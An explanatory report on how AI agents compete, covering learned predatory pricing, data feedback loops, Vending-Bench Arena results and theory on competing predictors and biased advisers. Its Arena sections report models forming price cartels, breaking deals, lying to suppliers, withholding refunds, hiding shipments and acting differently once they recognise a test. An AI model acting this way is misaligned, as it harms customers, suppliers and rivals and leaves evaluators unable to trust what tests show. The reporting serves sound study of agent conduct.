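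Suppose the third firm has a cost of 0.51 and charges 0.55 for three rounds, while its rivals charge exactly what their goods cost them. In the last round it charges whatever earns it the most:

| Round | Leader's demand | Each rival's demand | Leader's price | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.031 |
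| 4 | 1.84 | (gone) | 1.17 | 0.440 |

The leader could have earned 0.060 in the first round by charging 0.755. Instead it charges a low price, which takes demand from the rivals in every round, and they have no room to cut their own prices. After round 3 their demand falls to 0.75 and they leave. If they had stayed, the leader could have earned only about 0.245 in the last round. The leader never sells at a loss, so a regulator who looked only for sales below cost would miss the strategy.

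The researchers gave the firms no such plan. All three learned at the same time, using PPO in some runs and REINFORCE, a simpler method, in others. Each firm's reward was its total profit over the game. Each run had 1,000 updates, with 20,000 simulated games per update. With a cost of 0.51, the leader learned to start with a price close to cost, and one rival was out by the third round. The leader and the remaining rival then raised their prices. Letting firms see each other's demand made little difference.

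A strategy learned this way might work only because the rivals had learned badly. To check, the researchers held two firms' strategies fixed, divided the third firm's options into 32 steps and searched for its most profitable reply. No firm could have gained more than 0.032 over the whole game by changing its strategy, so the strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium. A leader with a clear cost advantage came within 5% of its best possible profit. Its rivals sometimes earned only about half of their best possible profits, but those profits were tiny. The search grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so the games were limited to four rounds.

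The leader drove out both rivals when its cost advantage was very large, and only one when the advantage was somewhat smaller. In both cases it recouped more than it had sacrificed, measured against the equilibrium of the same market without exit. As the gap narrowed further, all three firms stayed. When the third firm's cost was far enough above 0.8, the other two drove it out instead. The cost gap stayed fixed during each game, but when it was large enough, the lower-cost firms' share of the market grew.

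Customers sometimes gained from this predation. Compared with the no-exit equilibrium, they gained most when the leader's advantage was only just large enough to remove a rival, because the leader then had to cut its prices hardest. As the advantage grew, the leader gave up less profit to remove rivals and high prices came sooner, so customers gained less. Total welfare followed much the same pattern, and sometimes rose partly because the less efficient firms left. However, a four-round game leaves little time for high prices. A survivor that kept its position for years could easily take back more than customers had gained.

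Other learning agents may not find this strategy. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), small language models trained by reinforcement learning rarely tried a price war that would have been profitable, so they learned it only when the researchers forced it into their training.

### Customers, data and better products

A firm can also pull ahead without driving anyone out, if serving customers teaches it how to serve them better. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of Google Maps, which predicts traffic better as more drivers use it and so attracts more drivers. In their basic model, two firms compete, and in each period everyone buys from the one that offers better value for money. Only that firm learns, so it is further ahead in the next period and keeps winning.

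The firm that starts with more data may not win. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth $10 to each customer and can't improve. An entrant's product is worth $6, but would gain $2 with each period of use until it reached $14. If both products cost the same to make and the incumbent sells at cost, the entrant has to sell $4 below cost in the first period and $2 below in the second. It breaks even in the third, earns $2 per customer in the fourth and earns $4 in every period after that. If the entrant values a dollar one period later at 90 cents, the plan is worth about $22 per customer today, so the entrant takes over the market. If it values that dollar at only 50 cents, the plan loses $4.25 per customer and the incumbent stays ahead.

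In this model, the firm that creates more value over time wins, but customers don't benefit from everything it learns. The winner only has to match what the loser could offer, so it keeps the value of any further improvement. The result also depends on prices, because the entrant can make up for a weaker product with a discount. If both products were free, customers would choose whichever was better at the time, and the data would keep going to the incumbent.

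Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, study a market of this kind, in which two firms compete by investing in quality and earn the same amount from every user, for instance through advertising. Improving quality by *x* costs a firm

γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*),

where *D* is its market share in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovating and α is the importance of user data. With γ at 1 and α at 0.4, a firm with three quarters of the market pays 0.175 for an improvement of 0.5, and its rival pays 0.275. The leader can therefore improve more cheaply, which wins it more users and lowers its costs further.

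For almost any initial difference in quality, the market eventually tips, meaning that one firm takes it over and the other never regains more than a negligible share. Both firms then have little reason to innovate. The loser knows the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost. The leader already has the customers, and its data now serve mainly to keep others out.

In this model, the market tips only if quality has no upper limit and firms keep their data to themselves. If quality had a limit, the leader would improve more slowly as it got close, and the follower could catch up. If the firms shared their data, both would face the same costs and the leader would lose its advantage. But *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) points out that close competitors have the most useful data for each other, but customers choose between them by relative quality. A leader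 may therefore refuse an exchange that would improve both products. Forcing the leader to share can backfire in Hagiu and Wright's model, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to attract customers with low prices.

### Winning users before learning

The tipping model assumes that a larger market share makes innovation cheaper. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) instead simulated how services learn from their users. Two free services each had to find out which of ten options users liked best, and each saw results only from its own users. New users arrived one at a time and chose the service with the better average over its last 100 results.

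In one simulation, options tended to be either very good or very bad, and an incumbent served 200 users before its rival entered. The incumbent used Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. An entrant with the same algorithm won only 0.3% of later users, while a "greedy" entrant, which always picked the option that looked best at the moment, won 12%. The incumbent had both more data and an established reputation. When its only advantage was the data, the two entrants still won only about 1% and 15%.

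An early lead can also go to the worse learner. Thompson sampling learns more in the long run, but it loses some early users by trying bad options on them. When a service using it competed with one using the greedy algorithm, and both started together with little data, it won 30% of 10,000 users. When one user in ten chose a service at random, its share rose to 76%, because those users gave it enough data to recover from its poor start. A market with some careless or curious customers may therefore be less likely to lock in an early winner.

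### Growth against catch-up

The speed at which a lead feeds itself has to be weighed against the speed at which rivals close the gap. Suppose one vendor's agent starts 10 points ahead on some measure of capability. In each period, the vendor reinvests its extra money and data, which adds a certain percentage to the lead, while rivals' efforts to catch up take another percentage away. With invented rates, the lead develops as follows:

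| Reinvestment and catch-up rates | Start | After 2 periods | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 10 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 20%, falling by 2 points each period, and 10% | 10 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 10.9 |

The first lead more than doubles, and the second shrinks by almost two thirds. The third grows much like the first for a few periods, then shrinks because each round of reinvestment adds less than the one before. Early growth is therefore weak evidence that a lead will last.

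### What closes the gap

Web search provides some of the best evidence on diminishing returns to data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Microsoft's records of new search terms on Bing to estimate how results improve as searches accumulate. Each time the number of searches doubled, the click-through rate, a common measure of relevance, rose by roughly the same small amount. With all of Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

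The researchers combined this estimate with a field experiment on how people choose search engines. If people paid full attention, knew how good both engines were and could switch at no cost, Google's share of US desktop searches would fall from 88.9% to 75.8%. If the resulting change in data also affected quality, the share would be only slightly lower, at 75.7%. Allcott and colleagues call this part speculative because it rests on strong assumptions. Still, the results suggest that habit and unfamiliarity with Bing protect Google's lead far more than the feedback between data and quality does.

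Additional data may matter more where data are scarce. *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* reports an experiment that kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only how much data it used. More data on rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic studied, improved its results. An agent that handles unusual legal disputes or industrial parts might likewise keep learning from new customers long after a general shopping assistant has mostly stopped. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), a theoretical study of firms that learn by deploying machines such as robots, also finds that much depends on how long firms keep learning from each additional deployment.

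Rivals can also imitate a leader, as Bergemann and colleagues' small models imitated DeepSeek-R1's bargaining. Or they can start from the same model as the leader. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its agent Composer 2.5 from the published weights of another developer's model, Kimi 2.5. After further training on code and simulated agent tasks, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents. When anyone can download a strong starting model, a leader has to stay ahead through what it adds to that model.

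The effect of rivals' retraining is harder to judge because experiments often omit it. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained only the buyer. If rivals improve at the same pace, a leader can keep investing without getting further ahead. Similarly, in the speed race on stock exchanges, traders became faster while profits stayed roughly constant.

### Whether winning makes agents better

For an AI agent's early lead to grow through the full loop, the better agent has to win more business, the extra business has to bring in data or money, and these have to improve the agent faster than its rivals improve theirs. Cursor provides some evidence for the last two steps. The company trains Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on data about which suggestions users accept or reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions several times a day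 to collect fresh data. According to Cursor, one version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

These figures show that use can improve an agent, but they do not compare Tab with its rivals or show that the improvement won customers. Feedback may also become scarcer as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions too, which now arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. It expects agents working in the background to get feedback less often, but each response to be more informative because it would concern finished work.

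Nobody appears to have tested the whole feedback loop among competing AI agents. The bargaining and pricing experiments kept the underlying models fixed, so an agent's profits could not pay for a better model. A direct test would let several agents compete for customers over many rounds and retrain only some of them on data from the customers they won. If the leaders pulled further ahead only when they were retrained on those data, the feedback would be responsible for their growing lead.

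## Rival shopkeepers in Vending-Bench Arena

The sellers in the pricing experiments could do little except choose a price. In Vending-Bench Arena, LLM agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, and they can also write to their rivals, trade with them and make agreements. Andon Labs, the San Francisco company that built the simulation, explains the rules on its page *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its site. It looks for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks its machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. An agent's score is the money in its bank account at the end of the year.

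Andon Labs runs this test in a solo version, Vending-Bench 2, and in the Arena, where several models compete and each has its own score. Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to the company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechFeed reports that in one round the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The agents could complain about one another to a management address, but management never intervened.

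The first version of the test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), measured only whether a model could run a simple business for a long time without losing track. Every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in what the paper calls "meltdown" loops. Few agents with these problems could have organised price-fixing with their rivals. By 2026 the leading models made money over the whole year, and their methods became more interesting to study.

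An Arena agent can gain at the expense of its rivals, suppliers and customers. It can talk rivals into an agreement and then break it, or sell them stock at a high markup when they run out. It can also lie to suppliers about what others charge and refuse customers refunds they are owed. The final balance combines these gains with the profits from good shopkeeping.

### From a cartel to a cleaner winner

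In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel of all four agents in its game. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22–75%. GPT-5.2 may still have gained from these purchases, since an empty machine earns nothing. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Unlike the stock sales, these referrals could only hurt the rivals.

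Opus 4.6 treated suppliers and customers no better. It got a 40% price cut from one supplier by falsely claiming that it bought more than 500 units a month and ordered from nobody else. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar but never sent the money.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way and lost. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays the result from April. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid refunds and made more money, though it did take part in price cartels.

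Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and found none of the deception of earlier Claude models and less price fixing. Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena, but most of its problems had nothing to do with ethics. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also negotiated less well, and Opus 4.7 got prices about half as high. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of Coke well above its rivals' even after sales stopped. It did better with less reasoning, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and forced it to summarise and discard more information.

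Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, and it tried to enforce them. In one case, after agreeing to a deal, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also threatened a price war against an agent that charged less, pointing out that the other two had more money to survive one. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments had to infer such a threat from prices. When Opus 4.8 did turn down a cartel, it tended to mention possible penalties rather than ethics in its reasoning.

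### Fable 5 proposes, others decline

Claude Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena games in June and finished last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Two sellers have little power to keep prices high when a third sells the same drinks for less and customers choose by price.

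Because five games is a small sample, the company ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 games, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is still weak evidence of a difference, because if both models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Email volume explains only part of the gap, though, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

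Fable 5's reasoning often contradicted its conduct. In one run it ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as "market stabilization". According to NeuronFeed, it also publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching them would lead to much the same prices as a cartel but leave no agreement for anyone to find. Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

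### A price floor of $2.15

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, a cent below the agreed minimum.

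Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a price one cent lower can win nearly every sale, as undercutting by one step did in the market for identical goods. An agent that intends to cheat therefore has good reason to propose a price floor, because the agreement keeps its rivals' prices high and the agent then knows exactly how much to charge.

According to TechFeed, Opus 5 then accused Sol of manipulation and cut its own price, and Sol asked management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed that each agent sell different products. It rejected another price floor because this might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, although dividing up a market, as it had proposed, can violate the same law. Later it offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable items. It also abandoned an agreement with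 Kimi K3 and waited a week before saying so. During that week, Kimi faced low prices from both competitors.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all the games, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing. A rival that accepted would have depended on Opus 5 for both stock and prices. Sol still won the round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

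Sol won despite paying far more in refunds. Over six Arena games, Sol paid $655 and Opus 5 paid $8.54, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 saved about $108 a game by ignoring complaints, which is little compared with the roughly $7,000 it ended up with.

### No cartels, but false quotes

By September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 had played four Arena games against each other without colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

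All three new models deceived suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the company counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately invented the number. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the first one charged $2.45.

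GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the testers had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

These examples from Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 come from solo runs, so a model can start lying without rival agents, as long as it has someone to bargain with. A successful lie shifts surplus from the supplier to the shopkeeper, as a tougher bargaining agent does, but it works only while suppliers believe buyers. If every buyer invented quotes, suppliers would have reason to ignore all quotes, including the true ones. The simulation was not designed to measure that loss of trust.

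### Solo and Arena scores

Some press reports mixed up the two versions of the test. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both gave Opus 5's solo average of $11,182 as its result against competitors, which turned a second place into a win. For the five models with both figures, the scores compare as follows:

| | Solo balance | Arena balance | Difference |
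|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All five earned less with competitors than alone, and the solo ranking did not always hold in the Arena. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a shop alone, but not when they competed. Opus 4.7 has a higher solo average than GPT-5.5 but lost to it in the Arena in April. Running a shop well is apparently a different skill from competing well, just as bargaining skill was distinct from general ability in the agents trained to haggle.

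The balances also leave out what the models cost to run. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that averaged $15,515 when it ran alone. Astra earned $1,087 more than Sol but cost $706 more to run, which leaves it $381 ahead. At these prices it would stop being worth the extra cost if competition from equally good rivals reduced its earnings advantage by more than that.

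### Whether stronger models behave worse

If capability alone made models less honest, misconduct should become more common towards the top of the solo ranking. It doesn't:

| | Solo balance | Conduct across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, formed no cartels |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels, invented quotes, paid almost no refunds |
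| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Joined cartels, lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, formed no cartels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and broke it, paid refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, rejected cartels |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organised a cartel, lied to suppliers, withheld refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds, joined some cartels |

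GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, the three models that the testers had not seen lie to suppliers, rank first, sixth and last in the table. Sustained lying requires some capability, because an agent that forgets its orders can't keep up a false story for months. Beyond that level, something other than capability seems to determine how a model behaves.

Training is the most likely explanation. Until September, the GPT models in these tests had been honest with suppliers, while most of the recent Claude models had not. Opus 5.5 did not collude as Opus 5 had, but it still lied to suppliers, so a developer may be able to remove one kind of misconduct without removing another. Andon Labs suspects that models learn bad behaviour when their training environments reward it. Outsiders can't check this directly because they don't see the training.

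Instructions probably affect how much agents misbehave overall. Claude World quotes a line telling the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the instructions were stronger and threatened agents that fell behind with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the tests in that model's safety report. But instructions shared by every agent in a game can't explain why only some of them lie. To test the effect of instructions directly, researchers could repeat the same games with a rule against collusion and false claims. TechRepublic cites a different benchmark, on AI managers, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

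Opponents matter most for cartels, which need willing partners. GPT-5.5 took part in some in April but accepted none in June, when it faced different models. The September result can't be due only to a lack of partners, because Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected forming a cartel in its own reasoning. To separate the effect of a model's opponents from its own tendencies, the testers would have to put each model into the same line-ups, preferably many times.

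### Few games and no measure of customers' gains

The rankings are uncertain. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games, but if three models are equally good, one of them will win at least three out of four about a third of the time. Its lead of more than $2,400 is better evidence than the number of wins. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished only $164 apart. The small number of games matters less for examples of misconduct, since a single fabricated price list shows that a model will sometimes write one, though not how often.

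The models responded in very different ways to being told to care only about money, and GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the table without lying. This weakens another objection, that a model given such a goal will naturally act as if nothing else mattered. People do bluff in business and in games, and few would call a poker player dishonest. But companies may give agents equally narrow goals. TechRepublic recommends that they add explicit limits, such as a ban on false claims and on coordinating prices with competitors.

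The lack of any measure of consumer welfare is a harder problem to solve. The three balances totalled about $17,600 in July and $26,554 in September. The later models earned about half as much again without forming cartels, perhaps because they bought more cheaply, kept their machines better stocked or charged more. Customers would gain from better-stocked machines and lose from higher prices, but nobody has published the figures that would show which explanation is right.

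A list of broken promises can even mislead readers about how customers fared. When Sol charged $2.14 instead of $2.15, it cheated its rivals, but its customers saved a cent, and the price cuts that followed saved them more. The cartel that Opus 4.8 praised for holding perfectly was worse for customers than any of Opus 5's broken truces. Unpaid refunds, however, harm customers directly. A fuller test would record the prices people paid, the refunds they were owed and the purchases they gave up because a machine was empty or too expensive.

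### Models that recognise the test

Many of the agents seem to have known that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time", and Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Knowing this could make a model behave worse than it would in a real shop, because it thinks nobody is harmed, or better, because it expects someone to be checking. TechFeed reports that Petersson replied that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can.

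In November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised this particular test. A report in Chinese, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), quotes it recalling from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, missing the wholesale discounts, and paid 40% more for the same goods. It came twelfth in the solo ranking with $9,628, while the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had $16,484. The testers attribute only part of this result to its caution. It also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things.

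Good behaviour from such a model is hard to interpret. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested it on a different task that offered a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, the model might behave well in the Arena only because it recognises the benchmark.

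One remedy is to let agents do business with real people, as in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Among the businesses listed in early December 2026, Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs had made two and lost $503. The test is harder to dismiss as a game when the customers are real, but any deception would harm real people.

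## Better predictors competing for the same users

Search engines, music apps and medical chatbots often compete less on price than on how well they predict what each user needs. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) showed that competition can reverse the expected benefit of better predictions, so that more users get wrong answers after every provider receives better data. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached a more hopeful result, proving that a user who can choose among several biased AI advisers may do nearly as well as with a single adviser that fully shares the user's goals.

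### Three providers and a minority

Suppose 600 users need answer A and 400 need answer B. Three providers each try to win as many users as possible, but they have no data to tell the users apart, so each must give everyone the same answer. Users choose at random among the providers that give them the right answer, or among all three if none does.

If all three providers answer A, each wins about 333 users. A provider that switches to B wins all 400 users who need B. The other two keep 300 each, and neither would gain by switching too, because it would then get only 200. Every user can now find a correct provider, although the best single predictor is wrong for 400 of them.

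Now the data improve, and the providers can sort the same users into two groups. In a group of 750, 225 users need B. In a group of 250, 75 need A. A single predictor can answer A in the first group and B in the second, which makes it wrong for only 300 users. But serving the minority no longer pays:

| | Users won by giving the same answer as the others | Users won by serving the minority alone |
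|---|---|---|
| Before: all 1,000 users | 333 | 400 |
| After: group of 750 | 250 | 225 |
| After: group of 250 | 83 | 75 |

All three providers therefore give the majority's answer in both groups, and 300 users have no provider that answers correctly for them. Although the lowest error a single predictor can achieve has fallen from 40% to 30%, the users' error has risen from 0 to 30%. The providers as a group gain nothing from this loss, because they share the same 1,000 users before and after.

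Jagadeesan and colleagues proved a general version for *m* providers. Take any group of users that the data cannot divide further, and let α be the share who need the less common answer. If α is above 1/*m*, at least one provider serves the minority and nobody goes without a correct answer. If α is below 1/*m*, all providers copy each other and the whole minority gets a wrong answer. The users' overall error is the average across groups. With a single group, it looks like this:

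| Minority share (error of the best single predictor) | Users' error with 3 providers | With 5 providers | With 10 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Adding providers helps users because it shrinks the share each provider gets by copying the others. Users' error never exceeds that of the best single predictor, so competition leaves them no worse off than a monopoly would. They lose only when better data eliminate a variety of answers that had benefited them.

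With two equally well-known providers, α cannot exceed 1/2, so they always copy each other and better data always help. That changes if one has a stronger reputation and wins 70% of users whenever both are equally good. The larger provider then wants to match the smaller one, and the smaller one wants to differ, so both choose at random. About 19% of users end up without a correct answer when the minority is 40% of users, but when it is 29%, the entire minority does.

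### Tests on images and personal records

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for the same effect in 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Each photograph stood for a user who wanted it classified correctly. The providers trained simple classifiers on features from a ready-made image-recognition network and kept adjusting them in response to their rivals. The researchers repeated this with five networks and between three and eight providers.

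When the task was to tell cats, deer, dogs and frogs from everything else, three providers using a network called VGG16 served users better than three using AlexNet, even though a single classifier made substantially fewer errors with AlexNet. AlexNet served users better than the more accurate ResNet50 when there were five or eight providers, but worse when there were three or four. The researchers measured errors on the same photographs the providers trained on, so these results don't show how the providers would do on new ones.

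Copying is especially attractive under the assumption that users still pick a provider when every provider is wrong for them. If those users left the market instead, three providers that all ignored a 30% minority would each get 23% of users, and one of them would do better by serving the minority. The minority would then go unserved only if it made up less than 25% of users, compared with 33% when users always pick a provider.

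*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that better data can hurt users even when they are free to leave. In its experiments, competing providers repeatedly retrained classifiers on real records, such as whether defendants were arrested again. Competition increased the share of people who got a correct prediction from at least one provider by 28% when there were two providers and by 50% when there were six. But in one experiment with two providers, this share fell from 100% when the classifiers used only two facts about each person to 84% when they used all the available facts. Before the providers began responding to each other, using more facts had raised the share.

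Accuracy was also a poor guide to success. In a market with three providers, the one with the largest share of users, 36%, was right about fewer than half of them. It had specialised in people whom the other two got wrong.

Both papers leave out prices and any data that providers gain by winning users. They assume that users can tell, at least roughly, which provider is right for them, and that each provider gives each user a single answer. A chatbot that listed both A and B, or asked the user a question to find out which applied, could avoid the problem.

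### Advisers with opposite biases

Collina and colleagues model providers that care about what the user does rather than how many users they have. In their example, a doctor consults medical AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model is designed to help patients recover but also to favour its sponsor's drugs.

The key condition is that the user's interests lie within the mix of the advisers' interests. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) the payoff of adviser *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

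|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. No single adviser has to be close to the user. Their biases only have to cancel when weighted in this way, up to an error of ε.

Suppose drug X is right for half of all patients and drug Y for the other half. The doctor gets 1 for each right prescription. Each company's adviser also gets 1 for a right prescription, plus 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its company's drug. Both advisers therefore prefer their own drug for every patient. But the average of their payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1, so ε is 0. Average payoffs per patient are:

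| | Doctor | Adviser X | Adviser Y | Both advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor always prescribes X | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Doctor always prescribes the right drug | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The doctor tries both advisers and then uses the one that gives better results. If adviser X always recommends X, adviser Y can win the doctor over with honest advice and raise its payoff from 0.5 to 2. Y could earn even more by being only slightly more accurate than X, but X could then become slightly more accurate than Y. The advisers keep reducing their bias until both are honest, much as sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price falls to cost.

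The general proof uses the same idea:

1. Suppose that in equilibrium the user does worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser.
2. Any adviser could offer what the aligned one would, and the user would choose it.
3. Since no adviser gains by doing so, each must already earn at least as much as it would under aligned advice.
4. The same is then true of the weighted average of their payoffs. But that average matches the user's own payoff, so the user cannot be doing worse after all.

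If the match is only approximate, the user may fall short by up to 2ε. A user who consults all the advisers at once instead of choosing one has the same guarantee if an aligned adviser could tell the user enough to find the best action.

Collina and colleagues then tested how closely a mix of AI models can match a person. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to score 1,000 moral scenarios, treated its scores as the user's, and reworded its instructions 100 times to create imperfect copies. The best weighted mix of these copies had 52% less error than the best single copy. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%. A simple average did poorly, so the weights mattered. Comparing nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of real respondents gave similar results.

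These tests measure average error, whereas the full condition limits the error for every action and state. They also don't involve competition, which the researchers tested separately in small simulated games with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theory predicts, even in the worst equilibrium, and going from one adviser to two usually brought a large gain.

### Why both results can be true

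In the three-provider example, an aligned adviser would try to give every user the right answer, but would have no better data than anyone else. It would be wrong for 400 users at first and for 300 after the data improved. Under competition, every user had a correct answer available at first, but 300 had none afterwards. Users therefore started out far better off than with the aligned adviser and ended up equally well off. This is consistent with the guarantee given by Collina and colleagues, which allows users to lose an advantage over the aligned adviser as long as they don't end up much worse off than they would be with it.

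The obstacles also differ. The three providers are willing to serve everyone but cannot tell what each user needs. The drug companies' advisers know which drug is right but would prefer not to reveal it. Competition can make advisers reveal what they know, but it doesn't give them information that none of them has.

### When providers become alike

Similar predictors make mistakes on the same users, who are left without a correct answer. Similar advisers are biased in the same direction, so their biases don't cancel. If company X sponsored both of the doctor's advisers, each would get a payoff of 2.5 if the doctor always prescribed X and only 2 if both advised honestly, so neither would have a reason to be honest. The same could happen if every AI company trained its models to keep users talking for as long as possible.

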